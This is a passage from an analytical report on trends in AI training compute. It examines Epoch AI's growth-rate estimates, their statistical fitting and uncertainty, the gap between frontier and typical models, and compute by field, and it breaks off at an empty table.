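The benchmark estimate is probably the wrong one. OpenAI described the model's improvements as broader knowledge, better writing and a more refined personality, which may add little to scores on the usual benchmarks. The reference models may also have been unusually good at such tests for their size. A hardware estimate can be wrong too, because OpenAI may have used part of the cluster for something else, but that error would have to be very large to close the gap between the two estimates.

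OpenAI's estimated growth rate depends on which estimate is used. GPT-4.5 came out just under two years after GPT-4. Over that period, the compute used to train OpenAI's largest model grew by about 1.8 times a year based on the benchmark figure, or about 3.6 times a year based on the middle hardware figure. The higher rate is not far below the long-run trend for the field.

### What the gaps do to the trend

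Figures are missing most often for the newest and largest models, which are the ones people check for signs of a slowdown. Using only models whose developers publish both parameters and training tokens would avoid guesswork, but the trend would go flat after July 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B was released. It is the largest such model among the language models compared earlier. Grok-3, released only seven months later, took an estimated 12 times as much compute.

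Including the guesses creates other problems. If the reference models are out of date, imputed figures tend to be too high for newer models, which makes growth look faster. Models with no figure at all drop out, which makes growth look slower if they were among the largest. Some estimates also depend on earlier ones. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI started from a range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet based on benchmarks and a vague remark about cost. It assumed that Claude Sonnet 4 was somewhat larger and that Opus 4 was larger still, at between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The list gives Opus 4 as 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, the second-highest figure among the 33 models.

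These errors have little effect on growth rates measured over long periods, but a large effect over short ones. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and the figure for the latest model is wrong by a factor of 2.2, the average error of imputation. The estimated growth rate would be between 3.8 and 4.3 times a year if measured from a model 13 years older, but between 2.7 and 5.9 if measured from a model two years older. Using many models reduces this error if their errors are unrelated, but not if the errors all come from the same outdated curves or the same leaked figure for GPT-4.

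## The 2024 estimate of four to five times a year

The usual figure for training compute growth, four to five times a year, comes from a short study that Epoch AI published in May 2024. By then the database had compute estimates for 333 notable models released since 2010, up from 98 in Sevilla and colleagues' 2022 study.

Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date:

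log₁₀ C = a + b × t

Here C is a model's training compute and t is its release date in years. The program fits a and b by minimizing the sum of the squared vertical distances between the models and the line. The slope b is in powers of ten per year, so compute grows by a factor of 10^b each year. For notable models b is about 0.617, and 10^0.617 is about 4.1.

Epoch AI calculated the intervals by bootstrapping. It refitted the line to 1,000 random samples of its models, as Sevilla and colleagues had, and took the middle 90% of the growth rates.

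| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x–4.6x |
| Frontier (top 10 at release) | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x–5.7x |
| Frontier, without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6x–4.9x |

"Four to five times a year" is a rounded summary of these rates. Fits to the largest language models since mid-2020 and to the top models of individual companies also mostly gave rates close to 5x a year.

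The method gives imprecise estimates over short periods. For notable models released after February 2022, where the earlier study stopped, the estimate is 4.4x a year, with an interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. Compute would double every 20 months at the low end and every 3.4 months at the high end, which is the pace OpenAI reported in 2018.

### Testing for a change in the growth rate

A program can fit a straight line to any set of points, even if the line describes them poorly, so Epoch AI compared the straight line, which it calls a simple exponential, with three other shapes. A kinked exponential is two straight lines with different slopes that meet at some date, so the growth rate changes suddenly but compute does not jump. In a discontinuous exponential, the two lines need not meet, so compute can also jump or drop at the break. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate keeps rising, so the curve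 bends upward even on a logarithmic scale and would reach infinity at a finite date.

For the two shapes with a break, the program tried different dates for the break and kept the best one. It ignored any date that left fewer than ten models on either side.

A kinked line always fits at least as closely as a straight one, because it can imitate a straight line by giving both parts the same slope. A fair comparison has to penalize the extra freedom. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, does this with a formula:

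BIC = k × ln n − 2 × ln L

In this formula, k is the number of quantities the program can adjust, n is the number of models, and L measures how probable the data are if the fitted shape is right. Lower scores are better. With 333 models, each additional adjustable quantity adds 5.8 points to the score, so it is worthwhile only if the improved fit lowers the score by more than that. Lohn gives a rule of thumb that a difference below 2 is insignificant, 2 to 5 is weak evidence, and 5 to 10 is strong evidence.

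The second test, cross-validation, checks how well each shape predicts models that were not used to fit it. Epoch AI divided the models into ten groups, fitted the shape to nine of them and measured the squared errors on the tenth. It repeated this until each group had been held out once, then averaged the errors. The frontier results below exclude the two AlphaGo systems.

| Shape | Notable: BIC | Notable: prediction error | Frontier: BIC | Frontier: prediction error |
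|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple exponential | 1,351.9 | 3.27 | 222.4 | 0.53 |
| Kinked | 1,358.1 | 3.27 | 201.5 | 0.51 |
| Discontinuous | 1,361.3 | 3.28 | 203.2 | 0.54 |
| Hyperbolic | 1,354.5 | 3.24 | 261.6 | 0.76 |

For notable models, the straight line has the best BIC and the hyperbolic curve has a very slightly lower prediction error. Neither lead is secure. When Epoch AI repeated the comparison on its 1,000 random samples, the kinked line beat the straight one in 42% of them and the discontinuous one did so in 46%. (Random samples with repeats tend to favour flexible shapes, because BIC counts a repeated model as new evidence.)

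The kinked fit also gives an interval for recent growth in notable models that is too wide to be useful, from 3.9x to more than 100,000x a year. The upper end presumably comes from samples in which the program put the break in late 2023 and fitted the second line to a few months of releases. Epoch AI kept the straight line for notable models but said it could not rule out an acceleration.

Notable models also follow their trend loosely. Their average squared prediction error of 3.27 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.8 powers of ten, or a factor of more than 60 in either direction. Frontier models typically differ from their trend by a factor of about 5, partly because only models near the top count as frontier models.

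For frontier models, both shapes with a break scored about 20 points better than the straight line, and they scored better in all 1,000 samples. The hyperbolic curve scored much worse than the straight line, so the frontier data show no sign of steadily accelerating growth.

### The slowdown around 2018

Epoch AI prefers to describe frontier growth with a bent line, which changes slope in January 2018 and grows 4.2x a year after that. Lohn's bent line from 2023, fitted to a different selection of large models, scored 32 points better than a straight line on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC).

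Comparing three large models also shows a slowdown, without any curve fitting. In Epoch AI's current list, AlexNet in September 2012 took 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP to train, the image classifier ResNeXt-101 in May 2018 took 8.7 × 10^21, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023 took 5.0 × 10^25. The models are about 5.6 years apart. Compute grew by about 5.8 times a year between the first two and 4.7 times a year between the last two. Other models would give different rates, but the slowdown here doesn't depend on the AlphaGo systems.

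A BIC difference of 20 probably overstates the evidence, though. The formula treats each model's distance from the line as independent of the others. Frontier models' distances aren't independent, because a new model joins the list only if it exceeds the tenth-largest so far. Allowing for the bend also reduces the average squared error of the predictions only slightly, from 0.53 to 0.51.

The date of the slowdown is much less certain than its existence. With the kinked line, the interval for the bend runs from October 2016 to August 2019. Epoch AI labels this an 80% interval in one place and a 90% interval in another. With the discontinuous line, the interval runs from September 2014 to June 2020, which is a large part of the period under study.

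The size of the slowdown is uncertain too, and it may not have been a lasting change of pace. The discontinuous line gives growth of 4.8x a year after the break, with an interval of 3.8x to 6.0x, which includes the whole-period average of 5.3x. If growth after the break was that fast, frontier compute dropped below its old path once, around 2018, and then kept growing at about the same rate as before.

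Epoch AI offers one possible explanation but is not confident in it. In the early 2010s, experiments used much less computing power than was already available. Once developers saw that larger models worked better, they could scale up quickly by adding graphics chips to small clusters. Scaling beyond about 10^22 FLOP required large dedicated clusters and better chips, which were harder to get.

### How the analyst's choices change the rate

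The estimate of recent frontier growth depends most on whether AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are included. By the estimates used in 2024, they took far more computing power to train than any other model from 2017, just before the bend in the fitted line. Including them lowers the line's growth rate after 2018 from 4.2x to 3.3x a year. Between January 2018 and May 2024, that difference compounds to a factor of almost five.

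The effect depends on whether the two lines have to meet:

| Data | Kinked line: growth after the break | Discontinuous line: growth after the break |
|---|---|---|
| With AlphaGo Master and Zero | 3.3x (2.8x–4.1x) | 4.4x (3.7x–5.3x) |
| Without them | 4.2x (3.6x–4.9x) | 4.8x (3.8x–6.0x) |

In a kinked fit, the second line has to start where the first one ends. The AlphaGo systems raise that point, so the second line starts too high and climbs more slowly to reach the models of 2024. In a discontinuous fit, the second line can start lower, and the AlphaGo systems have less influence on its slope.

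Epoch AI reports that the best fit with AlphaGo included gives growth of 3.3x a year. But the study's appendix shows that the discontinuous line fits those data better, by 6 points of BIC, and gives 4.4x. The case for growth of at least 4x a year after 2018 is therefore somewhat stronger than a choice between 4.2x and 3.3x suggests, because the 3.3x fit is the only one of the four below 4x.

Leaving out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero is still a judgment call. Epoch AI argues that they are poor examples of modern machine learning because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data. The same could be said of other game-playing systems, such as DeepMind's AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, but the study does not mention excluding those. The practical reason for singling out the two AlphaGo systems is that they distort the fitted trend line.

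This may no longer be a problem. Epoch AI once described both systems as the first models above 10^23 FLOP, but now lists both below 10^21. By the newer figures, neither system was exceptional for 2017, and including them should change the slope very little.

The start year matters for frontier models mainly because their growth slowed around 2018. A straight line fitted from 2010 gives 5.3x a year, while one fitted from around 2018 gives about 4.2x. In a follow-up analysis of 63 frontier models released since 2018, Epoch AI left out models fine-tuned from existing ones and fitted a single straight line. It again found growth of 4.2x a year, with 80% of the bootstrap results between 3.7x and 4.6x. Starting in 2017 or 2019 gave very similar results, so the exact year makes little difference once the fast early growth is excluded.

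The number of models in the running top N makes even less difference. For every N from 5 to 20, growth from 2010 to May 2024 was between 5.15x and 5.44x a year, and the discontinuous line beat the straight one each time. The follow-up analysis also found stable rates for the top 5, 10 and 15. (The first of these checks appears to include the AlphaGo systems, since its results for the top 10 almost match the fit that has them. It therefore tests the break on the data where the break is most pronounced.)

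A different kind of rule gives a lower estimate, however. Epoch AI applied Sevilla and colleagues' 2022 rule for large-scale models to the 2024 data and got growth of 3.7x a year since 2010, with an interval of 3.4x to 4.0x. The top-10 rule gives 5.3x for the same period, and the two intervals don't come close to overlapping.

Part of the reason may be that the top-10 rule is easy to satisfy in the early years. The database has few models from around 2010, so even modest ones could be among the ten largest. Including them lowers the start of the trend line and makes it steeper. The older rule includes only models that stood out from their contemporaries, even in the first years.

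Epoch AI prefers the top-10 rule because it is simpler and less sensitive to outliers. Sevilla and colleagues similarly warned that a few outliers would probably dominate a trend based only on record holders. A top ten is a sensible compromise, but the choice of rule changes the estimated long-run rate by more than the published intervals suggest.

### What the intervals leave out

A bootstrap interval measures only how much the estimated growth rate would change with a different random mix of models from the same list. If the database contains a few unusual models, some random samples include them several times and others not at all, so the interval reflects their influence.

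The method treats the compute figures as correct. Independent errors in them still widen the interval, because they scatter the models more widely around the line. But errors that many models share do not affect the interval, because every random sample contains the same errors. Sevilla and colleagues randomly adjusted their estimates in 2022, but this did not account for shared errors either, because they drew a separate number for each model.

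A shared error biases the growth rate if it changes over time. Suppose the figures for frontier models were accurate in early 2018 but three times the true values by May 2024. True growth of about 3.5x a year would then look like 4.2x, and the bootstrap interval would be just as narrow. A factor of three is within the margin Epoch AI allows for an estimate with its best confidence grade.

Such a drift is plausible because estimates for recent models rely more on indirect evidence. Nobody knows whether the net error is upward or downward. In its later analysis of notable models, Epoch AI assumes that its estimates are unbiased.

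Missing models are a similar problem, because the random samples can include only models that have a compute figure in the database. The real uncertainty is therefore at least as wide as the interval of 3.7x to 4.6x for notable models.

### Predicting GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra from GPT-3

Epoch AI also checked whether growth of 4x or 5x a year would have predicted the largest models of 2023. The starting point is GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and came out in late May 2020. OpenAI released GPT-4 about 2.8 years later, and Google announced Gemini Ultra about 3.5 years later. At 4x a year, the prediction for GPT-4 is:

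3 × 10^23 × 4^2.8 ≈ 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP

The table gives the other predictions, along with two that use only models released before mid-2020.

| Growth per year | Prediction for GPT-4 (FLOP) | Prediction for Gemini Ultra (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2x (notable models, 2010 to June 2020) | 7.8 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| 4x | 1.5 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| 5x | 2.7 × 10^25 | 8.4 × 10^25 |
| 6.9x (frontier models, 2010 to June 2020) | 6.7 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^26 |
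| Epoch AI's estimate of the actual compute | 2.1 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^25 |

Estimated training compute grew about 4.5x a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 4.2x a year from GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra. Both estimates fall between the predictions for 4x and 5x annual growth.

This test is fairly easy to pass, because the range of 4x to 5x comes from data that includes GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra and should therefore fit them reasonably well. GPT-4's compute is too uncertain to favor either rate, since the leaked hardware details are compatible with both predictions. The result also depends on the starting point. GPT-3 took nearly three times as much compute as any earlier model in Epoch AI's current list. If the extrapolation starts instead from Meena, a Google chatbot from January 2020 that took 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, even growth of 5x a year gives only 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which is a little too low.

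The predictions from older data are a better guide to what a forecaster could have known. In mid-2020, the trend was 3.2x a year for notable models (interval 2.7x to 3.8x) and 6.9x a year for frontier models (interval 5.9x to 8.0x). The higher rate predicts almost nine times as much compute as the lower one for GPT-4, and about 15 times as much for Gemini Ultra. Predictions based on 4x and 5x a year differ by only about a factor of two. The compute estimates for both models lie inside the wider range, but that range would have been too wide to be of much use for planning.

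Someone interested in the largest models would naturally have chosen the frontier rate, and the prediction would have been about three times too high for GPT-4 and five times too high for Gemini Ultra. A slowdown around 2018 would produce this kind of error, since a line fitted to 2010–2020 still mostly reflects the faster early years. A narrow interval can also be misleading, as the frontier rate had one in 2020 and frontier growth over the next few years was well below it.

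Grok 4 provides a fairer test, because xAI released it in July 2025, more than a year after the study. Starting from Gemini Ultra's 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, training compute would have reached 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP by that date if it grew 4x a year, and 6.5 × 10^26 if it grew 5x. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is within that range. The forecast was accurate in this case, although one model isn't conclusive and Grok 4 was the largest known at the time.

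### Later versions of the rate

Epoch AI has since published several updates, and they are easy to mistake for revisions of a single number.

Epoch AI's September 2025 update for notable models gives a headline growth rate of 4.4x a year, but the table of results on the same page gives 4.7x, with a 90% interval of 4.3x to 5.2x, based on 428 models released since 2010. Epoch AI doesn't explain the difference. Both rates are higher than the 2024 estimate of 4.1x, but the update covers new models and may also reflect revised estimates for old ones. Epoch AI calculated the new interval from the standard error of the slope instead of by bootstrapping. Neither method accounts for errors shared across models or for models missing from the data.

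Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, and another of its summaries gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. This rate covers only language models that were in the top 5 by training compute. The page with the estimate is dated November 2026, but the trend line probably ends earlier. Epoch AI puts total growth since 2020 at about 10,000-fold, which takes 5.7 years at 5x a year, so a line starting in January 2020 would end in late 2025. Epoch AI also still lists Grok 4 as the largest training run. The rate is therefore weak evidence about growth during 2026.

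The growth rates for notable models and for frontier language models measure different things. In May 2024, for example, Google DeepMind released GenCast, a weather model that took 8.2 × 10^20 FLOP to train, and OpenAI released GPT-4o, which took an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The trend for notable models includes both, even though GPT-4o took more than 40,000 times as much compute, while the trend for frontier language models leaves out GenCast. If developers released many more small scientific models, the growth rate for notable models would fall even if the largest training runs kept growing as fast as before.

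The 5x yearly rate for frontier language models also differs from the 4.2x that Epoch AI found for all frontier models after 2018. It covers a period that starts two years later and ends later, and it excludes other kinds of AI. In early 2020, language models were just catching up with the largest systems in other fields, so their growth looks faster when measured from then. The uncertainty intervals overlap widely, so the two rates may not really differ, but five years of growth at 5x a year would lead to 2.4 times as much compute as growth at 4.2x.

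The headline estimates of annual growth rose from 4.1x in 2024 to 4.4x in 2025 and 5x in 2026, but most of that rise comes from comparing notable models with the largest language models, rather than from faster growth. In the 2024 study, the largest language models since mid-2020 were already growing at 5.0x a year, with an interval of 3.1x to 7.3x. The central estimate for that group has hardly changed since.

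## Frontier and typical models across fields of application

The largest AI model of 2025 took about 120 times as much compute to train as the median notable model of that year. In 2012, the largest took about twice as much as the median. The table uses Epoch AI's September 2025 list of notable models and includes only those with a compute estimate.

| Year | Models | Median (FLOP) | Largest (FLOP) | Largest ÷ median |
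|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 8 | 2.9 × 10^17 | 6.0 × 10^17 (Google's feature-learning system) | 2 |
| 2016 | 15 | 3.5 × 10^18 | 6.6 × 10^21 (GNMT) | 1,900 |
| 2020 | 32 | 1.0 × 10^21 | 3.1 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 310 |
| 2023 | 64 | 7.3 × 10^22 | 5.0 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | 690 |
| 2024 | 54 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 (GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B) | 12 |
| 2025, to 5 September | 22 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 120 |

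The ratio varies widely from year to year because the top figure depends on a single model and the median depends on which small models the list includes. The drop from 690 to 12 between 2023 and 2024 is probably due mostly to the time papers take to gather citations, which leaves recent years short of small models. Of the 64 models from 2023, 24 were trained with less than 10^22 FLOP, but only four of the 54 from 2024 were. The ratio for 2025 is probably too low for the same reason.

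If two groups grow at different rates, the gap between them changes by a constant factor each year:

gap after t years = gap at the start × (growth of the largest ÷ growth of the median)^t

Between 2012 and 2023, the largest model's training compute grew by a factor of about 5.2 a year and the median by about 3.1. The ratio between them therefore grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year, or roughly 340 (1.7^11) over the eleven years, from 2 to about 700.

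The trend lines from Epoch AI's 2024 study imply a smaller change, because they don't depend on one model at each end. If compute grew 5.3 times a year for frontier models and 4.1 times for notable ones, the gap would widen about 36-fold in 14 years. But frontier growth has been about 4.2 times a year since 2018, so on these figures the gap has hardly changed since then. The ratio in the table was also already high by 2016.

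The gap amounts to a delay of about three years, the time the frontier takes to grow 120-fold if it grows five-fold a year. The median model of 2025 took about 1.5 times as much compute to train as Minerva, a Google mathematics model that was the largest on the list for 2022.

### Why typical models are smaller

The obvious reason many models are trained with little computing power is money. At 40% utilization and $2 per hour for an Nvidia H100, the median notable model of 2025 would cost nearly $6 million to train. Many research groups work with only a handful of chips. *dnaHNet* (2026), for example, describes a family of DNA models trained on four GPUs each, and compares designs using training runs of less than 10^20 FLOP. Four H100s could finish a run of that size in under a day, but would need about 80 years to train the median notable model.

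Spending on compute also differs widely between companies. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much in one recent year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

Many tasks also don't need a huge model. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, led to a Nobel Prize. Training it took 3.0 × 10^21 FLOP in 2020, about a hundredth of what GPT-3 took that year. *GENEB* (2026) compares 40 models of DNA and other genetic sequences. None has more than 7 billion parameters, and 30 have fewer than a billion.

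Larger models aren't always better in biology. *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics* (2026) reports that small models trained for a single task often outperform large general ones and cost less to train. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), a review by a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, likewise found that purpose-built biology tools still beat large models on specific tasks.

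Even rich developers choose to train small models, mainly because small models are cheaper to run. In July 2024 Apple introduced one model for its servers, which took 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and another for phones and laptops, which took about a tenth as much. Meta released its protein model ESM2 in several sizes. The largest took 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP, while *ProtModernBERT* (2026) estimates that the version with 150 million parameters took about 10^21. The paper's own protein model, also called ProtModernBERT, was designed to need little compute and was trained on less than a seventh as much data as that smaller ESM2. The paper suggests that ESM2's advantage over ProtModernBERT comes partly from the larger scale of ESM2's training.

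### Universities and companies

Universities and academic institutes produced all ten models on Epoch AI's list from 2010 and 2011, but their share then fell steeply. Working without a company or other outside partner, they produced six of the eight models from 2012, about a fifth of those from 2020, eight of the 64 from 2023, one of the 54 from 2024 and none of the 22 from 2025.

In 2012 universities and companies trained models at a similar scale. The University of Toronto's AlexNet took almost four fifths as much compute as the largest company model. By 2023 the median training compute for the eight university models was 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP. The median for all notable models was about 60 times as high, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra took about 40,000 times as much compute as the university median. The single university model from 2024, Tsinghua University's robot-control model RDT-1B, took 4.1 × 10^22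 FLOP, about 1/900 of the compute used to train GPT-4o.

Some of the university figures also overstate how much compute the universities themselves used. The largest of the eight from 2023, FinGPT-13B, is listed at 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. But FinGPT is a version of Meta's Llama 2 adapted for finance, and the 6ND rule gives the same figure for pretraining the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens. Nearly all of the compute was therefore Meta's. Building on a company's open model lets a university work with a large model without paying to pretrain one.

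The cost rule and the wait for citations exaggerate the decline somewhat, but they don't account for most of it. Companies had come to dominate notable research at small scales as well as large ones. Of the 24 models from 2023 that took less than 10^22 FLOP to train, and so were far too cheap to qualify under the cost rule, only seven came from universities alone.

### How language models reached the frontier

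Until 2020, the record for training compute moved between fields. According to Epoch AI's current figures, it alternated between vision and language models until October 2015, when DeepMind's first AlphaGo took it for games. Google's translation system GNMT took it for language in September 2016, and the image classifier ResNeXt-101 took it for vision in May 2018. Nvidia's Megatron language models followed in September 2019. AlphaStar, DeepMind's player of the strategy game StarCraft II, took the record a month later at 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. If OpenAI's old estimate for AlphaGo Zero is right, however, games held the record from 2017 until GPT-3. Every record holder from GPT-3 (May 2020) onward has been a language model, although many of the later ones also handle images or sound.

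Epoch AI's 2024 study found that the compute used to train notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year between June 2017 and May 2024, with a 90% interval of 7.4 to 12.2. That is more than twice the rate for notable models as a whole. The study starts in June 2017 because Google published the Transformer that month and there is little data on earlier language models.

Training compute for the ten largest language models at any time grew about as fast over the whole period, at 10.0 times a year. But a straight line fits the data poorly. A line that bends in June 2020 scores 15 points better on the Bayesian information criterion, and it fit better than the straight line in 98% of the random samples. After the bend, growth slows to 5.0 times a year. A model that also allows a jump at the bend fits about equally well and gives 6.7 times a year, so the exact rate is uncertain. The date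 of the bend is also uncertain, with an interval from April 2019 to December 2021.

Epoch AI's explanation is that language models started far below the frontier and caught up. OpenAI's GPT-1 took 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP to train in June 2018, almost 500 times less than ResNeXt-101 a month earlier. Two years later, GPT-3 held the record. The training compute of OpenAI's language models had grown by a factor of about 130 a year, while the record for models of any kind had grown by a factor of 5.6 a year. OpenAI could catch up that quickly because other developers had already shown how to run much larger training jobs. After GPT-3, larger language models required larger training runs than anyone had attempted.

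Typical language models had more room to grow than the largest ones, which helps explain why their trend shows no clear bend. The 17 language models on the list from 2018 had a median training compute of 6.9 × 10^17 FLOP, and the largest used about 700 times as much. Many were small research models tested on a few standard collections of text. The 41 from 2023, including those that also handle images, had a median of 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and the largest used about 200 times as much.

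GNMT fits this account poorly. It came out nine months before the study's starting date and, by a rough estimate, took about 900 times as much compute as the original Transformer. If that estimate is about right, one language system had already reached the frontier in 2016, and starting with the Transformer makes later growth look faster. But GNMT was an exception among language models of its time, and the catching-up explanation still seems right for the field as a whole. That explanation also means that the growth rate of 9.5 times a year is a poor basis for forecasting the compute of the largest models.

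### Vision, games, images and sound

Specialized models in other fields are now far smaller than the largest language models. The table gives the largest specialized model in each field on Epoch AI's list up to September 2025, alongside an earlier landmark.

| Field | Earlier landmark (FLOP) | Largest specialized model (FLOP) | How many times smaller than Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | VideoMAE V2, 2023: 9.7 × 10^21 | Movie Gen Video, 2024: 1.6 × 10^24 | 310 |
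| Biology | AlphaFold, 2020: 1.0 × 10^20 | ESM3, 2024: 1.1 × 10^24 | 450 |
| Image generation | DALL-E, 2021: 4.7 × 10^22 | Parti, 2022: 5.1 × 10^23 | 980 |
| Vision | AlexNet, 2012: 4.7 × 10^17 | ViT-22B, 2023: 1.9 × 10^23 | 2,600 |
| Games | First AlphaGo, 2015: 3.8 × 10^20 | AlphaStar, 2019: 1.1 × 10^23 | 4,500 |
| Robotics | DD-PPO, 2019: 7.8 × 10^20 | OpenVLA, 2024: 1.1 × 10^23 | 4,500 |
| Speech and audio | DistBelief Speech, 2012: 3.1 × 10^17 | AudioGen, 2023: 9.5 × 10^21 | 53,000 |

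From AlexNet to Google's ViT-22B, the training compute of the largest vision models grew by a factor of about 3.5 a year. The list has no vision-only models from 2024 or 2025. General models such as GPT-4o interpret images as well as text, so much of the compute used for vision now counts as language-model compute.

The computing power used to train game-playing models peaked in 2019 with AlphaStar. OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, took 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP to train, a little over half of AlphaStar's total. DeepMind's Student of Games took 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP in 2021, and the latest game-playing model on the list, DreamerV3 from January 2023, took only 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

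The computing power used to train speech recognition models stopped growing at around the same time. A Google system from January 2020 took 8.2 × 10^21 FLOP to train, while OpenAI's popular Whisper, from September 2022, took about half that. AudioGen, which makes sounds from written descriptions, came three years after the Google system and took only 16% more.

The computing power used to train image generators has not grown steadily. Google's Parti (June 2022) was trained with 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP, but Stable Diffusion 3 (February 2024) used a tenth of that. In mid-2025, Epoch AI found that image models such as Recraft V3 were near the top of the leaderboards even though their developers probably lacked the resources for a training run of 10^25 FLOP.

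The training compute of video models is harder to estimate because the leading developers publish so little. Epoch AI's argument that Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3 probably passed 10^25 FLOP relies on Movie Gen having come close to that level. But Epoch AI's list of notable models puts Movie Gen at 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of the threshold. If that figure is right, Sora and Veo 2 could have used several times as much compute as Movie Gen and still be below 10^25 FLOP, so the case that they passed it is much weaker.

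### Biology

The computing power used to train biology models grew very fast for a time, but growth slowed while the models were still well below the frontier. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found that training compute for models of protein and DNA sequences had grown by a factor of 8 to 10 a year over six years, about as fast as for language models. *Announcing our expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025), which used a larger dataset of over 360 models, found rapid growth from 2017 to 2021, followed by a slowdown.

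A more detailed analysis by Epoch AI separates two kinds of model. Protein language models learn to predict sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as ordinary language models learn to predict text. Specialized models such as AlphaFold predict a particular property, usually a protein's shape, and the largest take about a tenth as much compute. Among the four largest models of each kind at any time, compute has grown 3.7 times a year for protein language models since May 2021 (interval 2.0 to 6.0) and 2.2 times a year for specialized models since May 2022 (interval 1.1 to 7.4).

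These rates are based on 18 models of the first kind and 17 of the second. Using the ten largest instead gives growth of 2.7 times a year for protein language models, with an interval of 0.7 to 8.3, so a decline is possible. The evidence that growth slowed is modest for protein language models, because the bent line scores only about two points better than a straight one.

The largest biology models have since been trained on DNA instead of proteins, and DNA offers far more training data. ESM3, a protein model from June 2024 with 98 billion parameters, took 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP to train. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe Evo 2, a DNA model from early 2025 with 40 billion parameters. It was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA. The 6ND rule gives an estimate of 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which agrees with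 Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes*, where Evo 2 is said to have taken about twice as much compute as ESM3.

A year later, *Designing AI-programmable therapeutics with the EDEN family of foundation models* (Munsamy, Ayres and colleagues, 2026) presented a model with 28 billion parameters trained on 9.7 trillion DNA tokens. The 6ND rule gives 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Basecamp Research, the company behind EDEN, gives 1.95 × 10^24 and calls the model "comparable in scale to GPT-4 class models", but GPT-4 took about eleven times that much by the usual estimate. EDEN took slightly less compute than Evo 2.

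### Robotics

The largest models for robotic manipulation tasks, such as folding laundry, typically use about 1% as much training compute as frontier models in other fields, according to Epoch AI. Some well-known ones use less. Figure AI's Helix, from February 2025, used 8.8 × 10^22 FLOP, about 0.2% of GPT-4o's training compute, and Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which followed two months later, used 6.1 × 10^22 FLOP.

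Much of this compute may have gone into pretraining a base model rather than into robot training. Developers usually start from a small open model already trained on images and text. According to ameliakmichael's newsletter, Helix uses one with 7 billion parameters. Pretraining Meta's Llama 2 7B took 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, so a similar base model could account for nearly all of Helix's figure.

FAI's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026), an essay from an American think tank, argues that the small base models already recognize objects and parse instructions well enough. Robotics companies are mostly trying to scale up their own models with their own data, so a larger language model does not automatically lead to a larger robot model. Epoch AI also doubts that a lack of compute is holding back robotic manipulation.

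### Has any other field passed 10^25 FLOP?

In mid-2025 Epoch AI searched for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and found no disclosed biology, audio or game-playing models at that scale. Epoch AI had not updated this finding by November 2026, so it provides little evidence about newer models.

The finding probably still holds for biology. If compute had kept growing 3.7 times a year from Evo 2, the largest biology model would have reached 10^25 FLOP around April 2026. EDEN, announced in January 2026, was no larger than Evo 2. In May 2026 the research organization Biohub (2026) released ESMC, a protein model trained on about 2.8 billion sequences. At around 300 amino acids per sequence, one pass through the data would cover about 0.8 trillion tokens. To reach 10^25 FLOP, the model would need about 2 trillion parameters with one pass, or 200 billion with ten passes, and even the smaller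 figure is twice the size of ESM3.

The threshold is more than 90 times the training compute of any game-playing model on Epoch AI's list. Whether any audio model exceeds it depends on how audio models are defined. GPT-4o, which is well above the threshold, understands and produces speech, and Epoch AI lists it under audio and speech as well as language. The 2025 finding therefore applies only to models built mainly for sound.

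## Chips, cluster size, training time and spending as sources of growth

A developer can increase training compute by using more chips, using faster chips, keeping the chips busier or running them for longer. Compute is the product of these four factors, so its yearly growth is the product of their growth rates. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln g(compute) = ln g(chips) + ln g(speed) + ln g(utilization) + ln g(time)

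Each g is the number by which a quantity multiplies in a year. A quantity's share of the growth is the logarithm of its g divided by the sum of the logarithms for all the quantities. For instance, if one quantity doubles and the only other one quadruples, the second accounts for two thirds of the growth.

### Growth since 2018

Epoch AI fitted a separate trend line to each factor except utilization, using the same frontier models used to estimate that training compute has grown 4.2x a year since 2018. The intervals contain the middle 80% of the results from 500 random samples.

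| Factor | Growth per year | 80% interval | Logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
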